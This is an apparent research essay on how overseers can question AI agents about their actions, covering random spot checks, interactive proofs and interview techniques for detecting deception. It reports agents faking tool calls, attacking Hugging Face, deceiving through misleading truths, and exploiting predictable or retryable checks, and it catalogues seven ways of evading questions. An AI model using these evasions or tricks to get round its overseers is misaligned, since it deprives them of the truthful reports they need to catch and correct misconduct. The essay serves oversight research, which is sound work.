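# Who chooses the questions when humans interrogate AI agents about their actions

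## Interrogating an AI agent, and the ways it can avoid answering

An AI agent is an AI system that acts as well as writes. It runs code, edits files, browses the web and operates other software, often for hours with nobody watching. Afterwards an overseer, who may be a person or a system acting for a person, has to decide whether the agent's actions were acceptable. One way to do this is to question the agent. But the agent usually has far more information about its own actions than the overseer does, and it can withhold that information without lying. How much it can withhold depends partly on whether the overseer, an adversarial AI model, or the agent itself chooses the questions. This choice also affects the burden that questioning places on an agent with nothing to hide.

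### Why overseers ask at all

Overseers would have less need to question an agent if they could read everything it did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Overseers rely on that evidence to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. They also need it after an incident. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) count working out what happened as part of oversight. Their tests of new models before release indicate that many properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

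An incident in July 2026 shows how much there can be to read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to post messages to one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the benchmark scored them. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

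The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, plus roughly 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

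One failure by an analysis agent looks a lot like evasion. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change, with an innocuous description, to a private Hugging Face repository. In its write-up, the analysis agent did not say explicitly that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no lie in the write-up and no specific evidence that the omission was intentional, but still judged it substantially misleading.

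The records had gaps too. Some agents had worked out how to fake a tool call, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. Those that METR found were small, obvious tests, but a careful fake would have been much harder to spot. The investigators also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

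Using AI to read transcripts closes some of the gap. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers now typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested such auditors on transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. With 5% of innocent transcripts wrongly flagged, the strongest caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Catching the rest meant sifting through more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but poorly suited to situations where an overseer must catch nearly every case. They also expect that people will need to ask models what they did and how.

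There is some direct evidence that asking helps. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that they could make misbehaviour easier to detect by asking a model follow-up questions and showing the monitor both the model's replies and the private reasoning it wrote while answering. An overseer who sees only the replies is in a weaker position.

### The parts of an interrogation

Take a coding agent that a company has told to repair a failing payment test. The agent finishes, and its log shows 200 actions. Four of them went outside its instructions:

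- It opened a password file belonging to another team.
- It used one of those passwords to copy a table of customer records.
- It switched off a security check that was blocking its change.
- It uploaded part of the company's code to an outside website.

The other 196 actions are ordinary work. The overseer can judge any single action correctly once someone points to it, but cannot review them all. A determined person could read 200 log entries, but the number stands in for transcripts on the scale METR faced. The log is complete and genuine, which is a generous assumption after the Hugging Face incident. The agent knows which four actions are the problem.

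Any interrogation of this agent has four parts: someone selects the question, someone answers it, the overseer can check some of the answer, and someone decides what to conclude. Checking matters more than it may seem. The overseer can look up whether the agent opened one file outside the payments folder, as it claims, but has nothing to look up if the agent replies that it acted in the spirit of the task.

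The model being questioned may also be in a different state from the agent that acted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had tried, during a UK AISI security test, to slip malicious code into software maintained by a real person with no part in the test. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. Then they either let it continue in a simulation or asked it direct questions. With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it gave that answer even more often when questioned, but attacked in every sample when allowed to continue.

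The investigators' choice of question affected what they could detect. When they asked whether an attack would cause harm, six of the seven models they tested acknowledged that it would, in circumstances where those six frequently attacked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did, so an investigator who used only that question would have missed half the cases.

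The rule that says who selects the questions is the question allocation, and for the coding agent there are three candidates.

An overseer who chooses the questions has no stake in hiding anything, but does not know where the four bad actions are. Most questions will therefore be about ordinary work, and the odds of asking about one of the four are simple to calculate. The overseer does have the advantage of unpredictability if the agent cannot guess what the next question will be about.

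An adversarial model, a second AI system tasked with exposing the first, can read all 200 entries and go straight to the suspicious ones. The overseer then depends on that second system, and METR's experience gives some reason to worry about this. Its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the misleading write-up of the code change, it replied that the first agent might have *overstated* the concern. However, METR had told these agents to analyse, and a model told to find fault could behave quite differently. It could also make the opposite mistake and raise many unfounded accusations against an honest agent.

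The remaining option is a self-report, an account of the agent's own conduct in which it decides what to raise. Nobody is better placed to find the four actions. If the agent is honest, it names them, and the overseer can check the four entries in minutes. A dishonest agent instead reports a few minor faults from the other 196.

### Seven ways of not answering

Suppose the overseer asks, "Did you use any password that you were not given for this task?" The true answer is yes, once, to copy customer records, and answering "No" would be a lie. Strategic non-answering means avoiding the information the question seeks, by any means short of a plain false answer, because giving it would hurt the agent. In honest ignorance, the agent does not have the information. This happens more often than one might think, because agents on long tasks routinely replace the record of their earlier work with a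 summary, which can omit a detail like a password.

| Form | Example reply | How it differs from the lie | When an honest agent might reply the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss credentials." | It asserts nothing about passwords | It has a real duty of confidence |
| Pretended misunderstanding | "Do you mean the password rules in the payment code?" | It only asks for clarification | The wording confused it |
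| Ambiguity | "I used the access available to me." | It is true if "available" includes passwords the agent found | It chose loose words and will tighten them on request |
| True reply to a different question | "I used the test database password as instructed." | Every word is true, about another password | It took the question too narrowly |
| Selective evidence | Three log entries, all showing authorised logins | The entries are genuine, and a fourth is missing | It searched the log and overlooked one |
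| Excess detail | A 40-page account with the login in one line on page 31 | The answer is in there | It cannot tell which details matter |
| Claimed ignorance | "I no longer have a record of which passwords I used." | It asserts nothing false about the actions | The summary dropped the detail |

Claiming ignorance is the evasion closest to lying, because the agent says something false about what it knows. It still belongs with the evasions because the overseer can check an action in the log but has no log of what the agent remembers. Pretending to misunderstand a question is hard to detect for the same reason. A refusal is obvious, but a selective answer can pass for a complete one.

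Current models do several of these things without any instruction to deceive. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated an office chat where personal agents had to divide up a team's work. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employee refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because of harassment. Another agent chaired the discussion and pressed anyone who turned down a task to name the actual obstacle. Of 140 agents, running on seven models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, and another 66 made no specific false claim but misdirected by presenting a true consideration as though it were their reason. The other 28 did not deceive anyone, and most of them declined to explain, even under pressure.

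So misleading truths were more common than lies, and all but eight of the 41 lies used some facts. These results come from a single scenario, and Taraz and colleagues do not offer the rates as an estimate of how often models deceive in general.

A variation on the experiment addresses the hardest problem, telling an evasive reply from an honest one in the same words. An agent could accept a 4 p.m. appointment with another colleague, which it was free to move, and then cite it as the reason for missing Bob's meeting. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in eight of ten runs. In a control version, where the employee had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually just asked to move the appointment. Comparing the two versions exposes the excuse, but an overseer questioning one agent about one real job has no control to compare against. In the main experiment, the same model made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20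 cases. A model that seldom constructs an excuse may readily use one that is already available, although stricter confidentiality instructions in the second test could explain part of the change. The coding agent took 196 ordinary actions, which give it plenty of true material for an excuse.

An agent's intent is an unreliable test of its answers. Twenty of the 41 agents that made false claims had first acknowledged in their private reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of those argued the doubt away before sending the message, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in Mythos 5, which often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the repository held a configuration file for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers use such tools. By the time an overseer asks, an agent like this may give an answer it now treats as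 true. The overseer can more reliably check whether the reply contains the requested information and whether the agent had access to it.

An agent may be right to withhold information it has. The secret in the office chat was an employee's account of harassment, and the agents that kept quiet were protecting it. Taraz and colleagues tested a weaker and a stronger instruction to keep confidences. The share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob fell from 71% with no instruction to 29% with the weaker one and 1% with the stronger. The share that avoided deception also fell, from 38% to about 20% under either instruction. Adding an order never to lie barely changed the number of agents that gave false or misdirecting answers. An overseer who penalises silence will therefore penalise some agents that had a good reason for it, and may push others from openly refusing to giving misleading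 answers, which are harder to notice.

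## When the overseer picks questions at random

An overseer who doesn't know which log entries record the coding agent's four bad actions can pick entries at random. Computer scientists have studied this kind of questioning since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover to decide whether a claim is true. The prover has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest, while the verifier is honest but has limited time. In an interrogation, the agent is the prover and the overseer is the verifier.

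A good protocol has to be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability, which protects an honest agent from an overseer who might wrongly reject its account. Soundness means that, whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated, low probability. This protects the overseer from an evasive agent. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) set these probabilities at two thirds and one third, and note that repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error as small as desired.

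In theory, any claim that has an interactive proof also has one with perfect completeness, meaning that an honest prover always succeeds. But if the verifier insists on perfect soundness, meaning that it never accepts a false claim, it can verify no more with random questions than it could without them.

### Why predictable questions add nothing

Suppose the verifier follows a fixed script, in which each question can depend on the earlier answers but not on chance. A prover who knows the script can work out the first question, write an answer, work out the second question from that answer, and continue until it has a whole conversation that ends in acceptance. It can then hand over the conversation as a document, and the verifier only has to check that the script would have produced those questions and that verdict.

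Arora and Barak use this argument to show that interactive proofs with predictable questions can establish exactly the claims in NP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a reasonably short written proof that a computer can check quickly. Sudoku is a familiar example, because a completed grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find. A conversation with predictable questions can therefore prove only what a written proof could.

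The coding agent can prepare its answers to a fixed list of questions beforehand. If it knows the list before it starts work, it can also plan its actions around the questions. For example, an agent that expects the overseer to look up every tenth entry can keep its misconduct to the other entries and then answer every question truthfully and in full.

Arora and Barak illustrate random questions with a taste test. Marla claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes in which cup, Marla tastes both, and they repeat this 50 times. Someone who cannot taste the difference has about one chance in a quadrillion of getting all 50 right. But if Marla knew the results of the coin tosses in advance, she could get a perfect score without tasting anything.

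Randomness greatly increases what a verifier can establish. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that a verifier who asks random questions can check every claim in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game of limited length. A full written proof would have to cover every reply the opponent might make at every turn. Complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains far more than NP.

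The verifier does not have to keep the coin tosses secret for long. Arora and Barak report that any interactive proof with hidden coins can be converted, with two extra rounds, into one where the verifier reveals every toss as it happens. The only requirement is that the prover not know future tosses. An overseer can therefore publish the whole questioning procedure, as long as the questions are drawn after the agent has finished acting and can no longer change the log.

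### How many entries the overseer has to draw

Suppose k of the J actions in the log are bad. One random draw misses all of them with probability 1 − k/J. If the overseer makes n independent draws, and may draw the same entry twice, the chance of hitting at least one bad action is

1 − (1 − k/J)^n.

If four of the 200 actions in a log are bad, each random draw has a 2% chance of picking a bad one, and 20 draws have a 33% chance of picking at least one. An overseer who wants to be 95% sure of picking at least one needs 149 draws if the same action can be drawn twice. Without repeats, the overseer needs 105 draws, which is still more than half the log.

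| Bad actions among 200 | Chance of a hit in 20 draws, repeats allowed | Same, no repeats | Draws for a 95% chance, repeats allowed | Same, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 29 | 27 |
| 4 | 33% | 35% | 149 | 105 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 10% | 598 | 190 |

Random selection works worst when there is only one bad action. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the overseer has to read 190 of the 200 entries, which is only slightly less work than reading them all.

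With repeats allowed, the number of draws needed depends on the proportion of bad actions, not on the length of the log. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad action, the overseer needs roughly 3J/k draws, where J is the number of actions and k is the number of bad ones. If 200 of 10,000 actions are bad, that takes 149 draws. If one of the 10,000 is bad, the overseer needs to read 9,500 different entries for the same chance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks on the computations of AI companies, uses the same arithmetic in a more favourable case. If a company has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of a computation, a customer who checks ten blocks has about a 65% chance of noticing.

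Random sampling is therefore much better at finding habits than single acts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors randomly select pieces of work at AI companies and ask the staff responsible to explain them without help from AI. The aim is to detect teams that systematically fail to understand what their AI systems have produced. If a quarter of a team's work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Random sampling is much less likely to catch an agent that needs to upload stolen code only once.

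The overseer can improve the odds by sorting the log first. Suppose a simple search picks out 40 entries that involve passwords, security settings or outside websites, and all four bad actions are among them. Twenty draws from those 40, without repeats, then have a 95% chance of hitting at least one, compared with 35% for 20 draws from the whole log. But if the agent knows that the overseer never looks at the other 160 entries, it can try to make its bad actions look like those. To prevent this, the overseer has to keep some draws for the whole log.

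### Turning clean checks into a verdict

If 20 randomly chosen questions reveal no problems, the overseer still has to decide whether to clear the agent. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when a run of clean checks is enough to do so, given that people make mistakes and even an honest large language model (LLM) sometimes gives an inadequate answer.

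Their main example is a conference schedule that an LLM has written and claims is free of conflicts. The organiser begins by breaking the claim into a complete list of requirements, for instance that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. The schedule and the records behind it stay fixed from then on. For the coding agent, the claim would be that all 200 actions were within its instructions, and the list would be the log itself. The review then goes as follows:

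1. The organiser draws a requirement at random and asks the LLM for the records that bear on it.
2. The organiser compares those records with the originals and decides whether the requirement holds.
3. If the records do not match or the requirement does not hold, the organiser rejects the claim immediately.
4. If the check passes, it adds a fixed amount of evidence. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance.
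5. If the organiser runs out of rounds before that, the default is rejection.

The organiser may also ask the LLM to explain something. Such questions can help the organiser decide what to look at next, but they use up a round and add no evidence. A check can count towards acceptance only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it.

Most of the coding agent's possible evasions do not work under these rules. If it refuses, answers vaguely or gives a true reply about a different password, the requested record is missing and the check fails. A reply over the length limit ends the review. Selecting evidence does not help either, because the overseer's list determines what the agent is asked about. The agent must not have written that list, or it could have left out the four bad entries. The log must also be genuine, and some of the agents in METR's investigation had learned to fake their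 tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues note that rejecting a claim does not show that it is false. How much a missing answer should count against an agent is a separate question. They also leave open whether the conversation adds anything beyond what the overseer would learn from reading the same records. An overseer with the complete log could read entry 57 directly. The agent's answers are more useful when the overseer would need a long time to find and assemble the relevant records.

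The soundness theorem limits the risk that the organiser accepts a false claim. If the claim is false, at least one of the J requirements fails, and a random check picks a failed one with probability at least 1/J. The organiser can make mistakes but carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, so a false claim passes a check with probability at most 1 − c/J. The evidence starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 1/(1 − c/J), and a failure sets it to zero. The organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable risk. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20.

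Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the LLM does. When the claim is false, the evidence for it does not grow on average, because the expected gain from passing a check is no larger than the expected loss from failing it. A quantity that starts at 1, never falls below zero and does not grow on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

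The proof requires the two limits, on how often a false claim passes and how often the organiser makes a mistake, to hold at every point in every possible conversation, though the LLM need not be honest or the rounds independent. The limits must hold even when the LLM gives accurate records but arranges them to be hard to check. An agent that buries a login on page 31 of a 40-page account is attacking c, and an average success rate from ordinary reviews would not show that c holds up against this tactic.

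The completeness theorem gives a minimum chance that a true claim from an honest LLM is accepted. This minimum is the probability that the LLM answers adequately times the probability that the organiser checks correctly, multiplied across all the rounds needed. The theorem assumes that an adequate answer, correctly checked, never fails a true claim, and that the threshold can be reached within the budget. An honest agent that has replaced part of its record with a summary may not be able to answer adequately, which lowers its guaranteed chance of acceptance.

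The overseer does not know that the coding agent took four bad actions, so the theorems' guarantee has to cover the case of just one. Even an overseer who never makes a mistake needs 598 clean checks to bring the risk of clearing a guilty agent down to 5%. If the overseer makes a mistake in one check out of 1,000, the review takes 599 checks, and an honest agent that always answers adequately is guaranteed only a 55% chance of being cleared. Adding more checks would further reduce the risk of clearing a guilty agent, but it would also make the overseer more likely to fail an innocent one by mistake.

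Zhang and colleagues report a similar result for a schedule with 100 requirements. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, limiting the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5% requires 332 checks that find no problem, so an organiser limited to 20 rounds will reject every schedule, good or bad. They point out that checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, shows whether the schedule is good.

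### Follow-up questions

An overseer who asks only random questions cannot pursue a suspicious answer, but basing every question on the agent's previous answers gives the agent some control over the questions. For example, the coding agent could mention an untidy change to the test database, and the overseer might spend the remaining rounds on databases.

Zhang and colleagues combine random questions with follow-ups that the overseer chooses. Before each round, the overseer sets the probability that the question will be drawn at random from the complete list. Otherwise, the overseer asks whatever seems most useful. The agent can't see how the question was chosen, so it cannot save its careful answers for the random ones. The soundness guarantee holds even if the follow-ups never catch anything.

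The drawback is that a passed round provides less evidence. If one question in five is random, the schedule with 100 requirements takes 1,663 clean checks instead of 332. Follow-up questions may be much better at finding problems than random ones, but the overseer cannot rely on this without a separate argument for how often follow-up questions would expose a false claim.

### What the simulations tested

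Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, without human participants, in which one LLM defended an answer and a second LLM challenged it. The second LLM did not draw random checks or add up evidence towards a threshold, so the simulations did not test the theorems. They do give some idea of how well one model can judge another by questioning it freely.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged its answers. The answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. The gap was similar for a pair of GPT-5.4 models but small for a pair of Gemini models. When Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 runs. When they also told Sonnet that its challenger was a smaller model, Haiku accepted it in 18, a difference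 that could easily be chance.

On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did much worse. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers but only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check these answers and challenged only the parts it partly understood. An overseer who knows less than the agent could easily do the same.

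### Why mathematics needs so few questions

Random questions can verify any claim in PSPACE but struggle with a log of 200 entries because each question tests much more of the claim in the first case than in the second. Zhang and colleagues give an example where each question tests a lot. An LLM claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 tables of numbers, which gives a result with 400 entries. The verifier draws a random column of zeros and ones and multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by it, rather than checking a single entry. If even one of the 400 entries is wrong, the two sides disagree at least half the time. If humans are as reliable as Zhang and colleagues assume, five such checks accept a wrong result at most about 3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time.

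The log has no such structure, so the agent can answer a question about entry 57 honestly while hiding what happened in entry 112.

Shamir's theorem is also hard to apply here because it covers claims about fully specified computations, while whether the agent's actions were acceptable depends on human judgement, which nobody has written down as a computation. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for ways to verify a single AI system's work when it depends on many such judgements. ("Debate" refers to protocols in which two AI systems argue against each other.) In one of their protocols, the prover does the whole task, records each judgement it relied on, and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the record. This commits the prover to every entry, because a record changed later would not match the fingerprint. The prover then proves that the recorded judgements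 lead to the result it claims. Finally, the verifier picks some entries at random, and the prover has to reveal them for comparison with what a human would say.

This works when the result is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in 2% of the judgements, the verifier draws 100 entries. If the prover has falsified more than 2%, the chance that the draw misses every false entry is at most about 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces it further. Chen and colleagues think many tasks could be made robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

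If one stolen table of customer records is enough to make the coding agent's conduct unacceptable, the verdict on the agent is not robust. The tolerance would have to be below one in 200, and by the same rule the verifier would need more than 400 draws. The protocol would better suit a question such as whether the agent followed the company's coding standards in nearly all of its work. Chen and colleagues have not tried their protocols on real tasks, and they leave open which tasks would qualify.

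### Who makes the draw

All of these guarantees depend on the questions being chosen truly at random, which is a problem if the overseer is itself an AI model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to a human reviewer, chosen at random. GPT-6 Sol picked a reasonable-looking 17 requests from a batch of 1,008, but all 17 were among the 18 whose identification numbers were in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this rule and could choose their requests' identification numbers could avoid review. In an earlier batch of the same size, the other three models picked four, two and zero requests.

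Telling the models not to use the identification number made matters worse, because they then stopped picking requests at all. Supplying a random number from outside with each request did work. Each of the four models followed the supplied number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether a hostile agent would exploit a predictable reviewer, but an overseer has no reason to take that risk when a few lines of ordinary code can choose at random.

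Cryptographers have a way to let the prover generate its own questions. In many of their protocols, the prover sends a commitment, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover responds to it. In the Fiat–Shamir method, which *The Fiat-Shamir Transformation in a Quantum World* (2013) sets out, the prover computes the challenge itself by applying a public hash function to the claim being proved and the commitment. A hash function turns any text into a short string that looks random and changes completely if one character changes. The prover cannot tell which challenge a commitment will produce until it computes the hash, and anyone can repeat the calculation later to confirm that the prover used the right challenge, so no verifier has to be present.

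The prover can, however, try again. Suppose the coding agent writes an account of its work, and the hash of that account selects 20 log entries for it to explain. If the selection includes a bad action, the agent can reword a sentence and compute a new hash. Two thirds of all selections miss the four bad actions, so one or two attempts will usually be enough. Even if the hash selected 149 entries, the agent would need only about 20 attempts on average. When an overseer draws the entries, the draw happens once and the agent cannot repeat it.

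The method is safe only when the chance of an easy challenge is so small that an agent can't feasibly make enough attempts to find one. As *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022) explains, a prover that can compute q hashes may multiply its chance of cheating successfully by as much as q^k in a protocol with k rounds. To reduce the coding agent's chance of escaping detection to one in a billion per attempt, the hash would have to select 1,026 entries, with repeats, from a log of 200.

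The usual security proofs also treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) says that even with a perfectly random hash function, the original protocol must also have a property called state-restoration soundness. Roughly, this means the protocol must remain sound against a prover that can return to an earlier point and try a different message.

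For a long time, the only protocols known to be secure with an ideal hash function but insecure with every real one had been built specifically to fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found such a failure in a standard protocol that people use in practice. Whatever hash function the designers choose, an attacker can construct a computation for which the protocol accepts a false result. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes the circumstances as still highly contrived, but concludes that general proofs of Fiat-Shamir's security are now impossible. An overseer can avoid relying on Fiat-Shamir by drawing the questions independently after the agent has submitted its account.

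## When the overseer picks questions the agent does not expect

Choosing questions at random makes no use of the overseer's suspicions. An overseer who has noticed something odd in the log, or who can guess which questions the agent has prepared for, might do better by choosing questions deliberately. Psychologists have studied this kind of questioning in people for decades, usually with mock crimes so that they know who is lying.

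Experience does not seem to be enough to detect deception. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), 30 criminal investigators with an average of almost 22 years of police service asked students whatever questions they liked. Some of the students had taken part in a fake drug deal and others had not. The investigators judged 56.7% of the students correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing, and scored the same when they watched a colleague's interrogation on video.

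### Questions a liar has not rehearsed

A liar who expects an interview usually prepares by guessing the questions and working out answers. If the interviewer asks something else, the liar has to invent an answer on the spot, while an honest person only has to remember. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2009) tested this idea on pairs of people. Some pairs had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, and others only pretended they had. The interviewer questioned each person alone, beginning with questions a liar would expect, such as what the two did there. The interviewer then asked about space and time, such as where they sat relative to the front door and how long the food took to arrive, and also asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant.

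Lying pairs agreed with each other about as well as honest pairs did on the expected questions, but less well on the unexpected ones. Vrij and colleagues could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers from the answers to the unexpected questions, and the drawings were especially useful.

That figure comes from comparing two people's answers after the interviews. An interviewer usually has to judge one person's answers as they come. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) tested whether interviewers could do this. Sixty students fetched boxes from a building across a university campus, and another 60 had five minutes to prepare a lie that they had done so. Ten trained interviewers each worked from fixed lists of ten questions. The first five were always the same general questions, and the last five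 varied.

| Last five questions | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general questions | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| How they planned the task | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Details of space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Accuracy was 54% across all the interviews, and the differences between the three kinds of question were not statistically significant. With only 40 interviews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from asking about space and time. Honest students also found the unexpected questions harder, which counts against the usual explanation. A separate group who read the transcripts judged more accurately when the interviews contained unexpected questions, so the answers may have held clues that the interviewers did not notice.

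Other experiments have had mixed results. *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung* (Liu, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) found that children's willingness to answer unexpected questions helped to distinguish liars from truth-tellers, but adults who watched these interviews were no better at telling them apart than adults who watched ordinary interviews. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* compared participants who planned to install a virus on a computer with participants who planned to install presentation software, and found no difference in how detailed or plausible their answers were.

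Parkhouse and Ormerod describe a meta-analysis in which techniques meant to make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions, gave 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Critics objected that the average mixed people's judgements with the output of statistical software. When they separated the two, the software was right 78% of the time and people 62%. Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, looked only at people's judgements and found an average accuracy of 60%, which fell to 55% after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Observers who knew which signs to look for were right 76% of the time, and the others 52%. An overseer therefore has to decide in advance both what to ask and what would count as a bad answer.

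Evasion is itself one such sign. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 24 people committed a mock crime and claimed to have spent the time on innocent tasks. Another 24 people had really done those tasks. Before the interview, the guilty participants could ask the experimenter for any details they thought they would need. The interviewer then asked 16 questions, half of them about minor details such as the number of chairs in a room, and demanded quick answers. A week later, without warning, each participant had to answer the same questions again.

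The researchers counted an answer as evasive if it gave no information, such as not remembering which wall a poster was on or denying that there had been a poster. Using evasive answers alone, statistical software classified 87% of the participants correctly. Adding contradictions between the two interviews raised this to 94%. The interviewers classified 54% correctly. Masip and colleagues later gave the transcripts to students and police officers, and those told to count evasive answers did better than those who only looked for contradictions.

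This is encouraging for an overseer worried about strategic non-answering, but the method would misjudge some honest AI agents. The innocent participants had done the tasks and could mostly remember them. An honest coding agent whose earlier work has been replaced by a summary may have lost the minor details that these questions ask about, and would then answer like a guilty person. The overseer can reduce this problem by asking only about details in the agent's surviving record.

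Comparing two separate accounts, as in the restaurant experiment, is also less informative with AI agents. An overseer can easily question two copies of an agent separately, but both may well invent the same detail because they run on the same model. Checking the answer against the log avoids this problem, provided the log is genuine.

### Keeping the evidence back

An interviewer who has evidence can choose when to reveal it. Police often begin by telling a suspect what they know, which lets a guilty suspect build a story around it. Hartwig studied interviews in which the suspect is asked for an account before the interviewer reveals the evidence. Innocent suspects tend to describe what happened, including details that might look bad, because they believe their innocence will show. Guilty suspects who don't know what evidence the interviewer has often omit or deny such details.

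In one of Hartwig's experiments, guilty students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Innocent students visited the same shop on an errand that required them to touch the briefcase, so witness reports and fingerprints pointed equally to both groups. Observers who watched the interviews judged just over 60% of the suspects correctly when the interviewer revealed the evidence at the end, compared with just over 42% when the interviewer revealed it at the start. Late disclosure helped observers mainly with liars, and they still misjudged almost half of the innocent suspects.

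Hartwig then taught a more deliberate version to 41 police trainees in a session of about three hours, and compared them with 41 who had no such training. The trained interviewers followed a sequence:

1. They went through the case file and planned questions about each piece of evidence.
2. They asked the suspect for a free account, without mentioning any evidence.
3. They asked specific questions that touched on the evidence but did not reveal it. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, they would ask whether the suspect owned a car, what it looked like and where it had been that day.
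4. They disclosed the evidence and compared it with what the suspect had said.

Trained interviewers judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, and untrained interviewers 56.1%. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, but innocent suspects' statements fitted the evidence equally well with either kind of interviewer. This matters for honest agents because the questions put pressure on liars without pushing truthful people into contradictions.

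Later research supports the basic effect, but its size is less certain. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often than innocent ones, and do so more when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually than when it comes first. The reviewers urge considerable caution about the size of some of these effects because their data show signs that small studies have inflated them.

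The technique also applies to the coding agent. Suppose the overseer has drawn 20 random log entries and one of them records the agent switching off the security check. If the overseer asks why, the agent learns what the overseer knows. The overseer can instead ask for a general account of the work, then ask which settings the agent changed, whether anything blocked its progress and, if so, how it got past the obstacle. The agent then commits to an answer before it knows how the overseer will use it. If the agent lists three harmless settings and omits the security check, the overseer can see that the list is incomplete.

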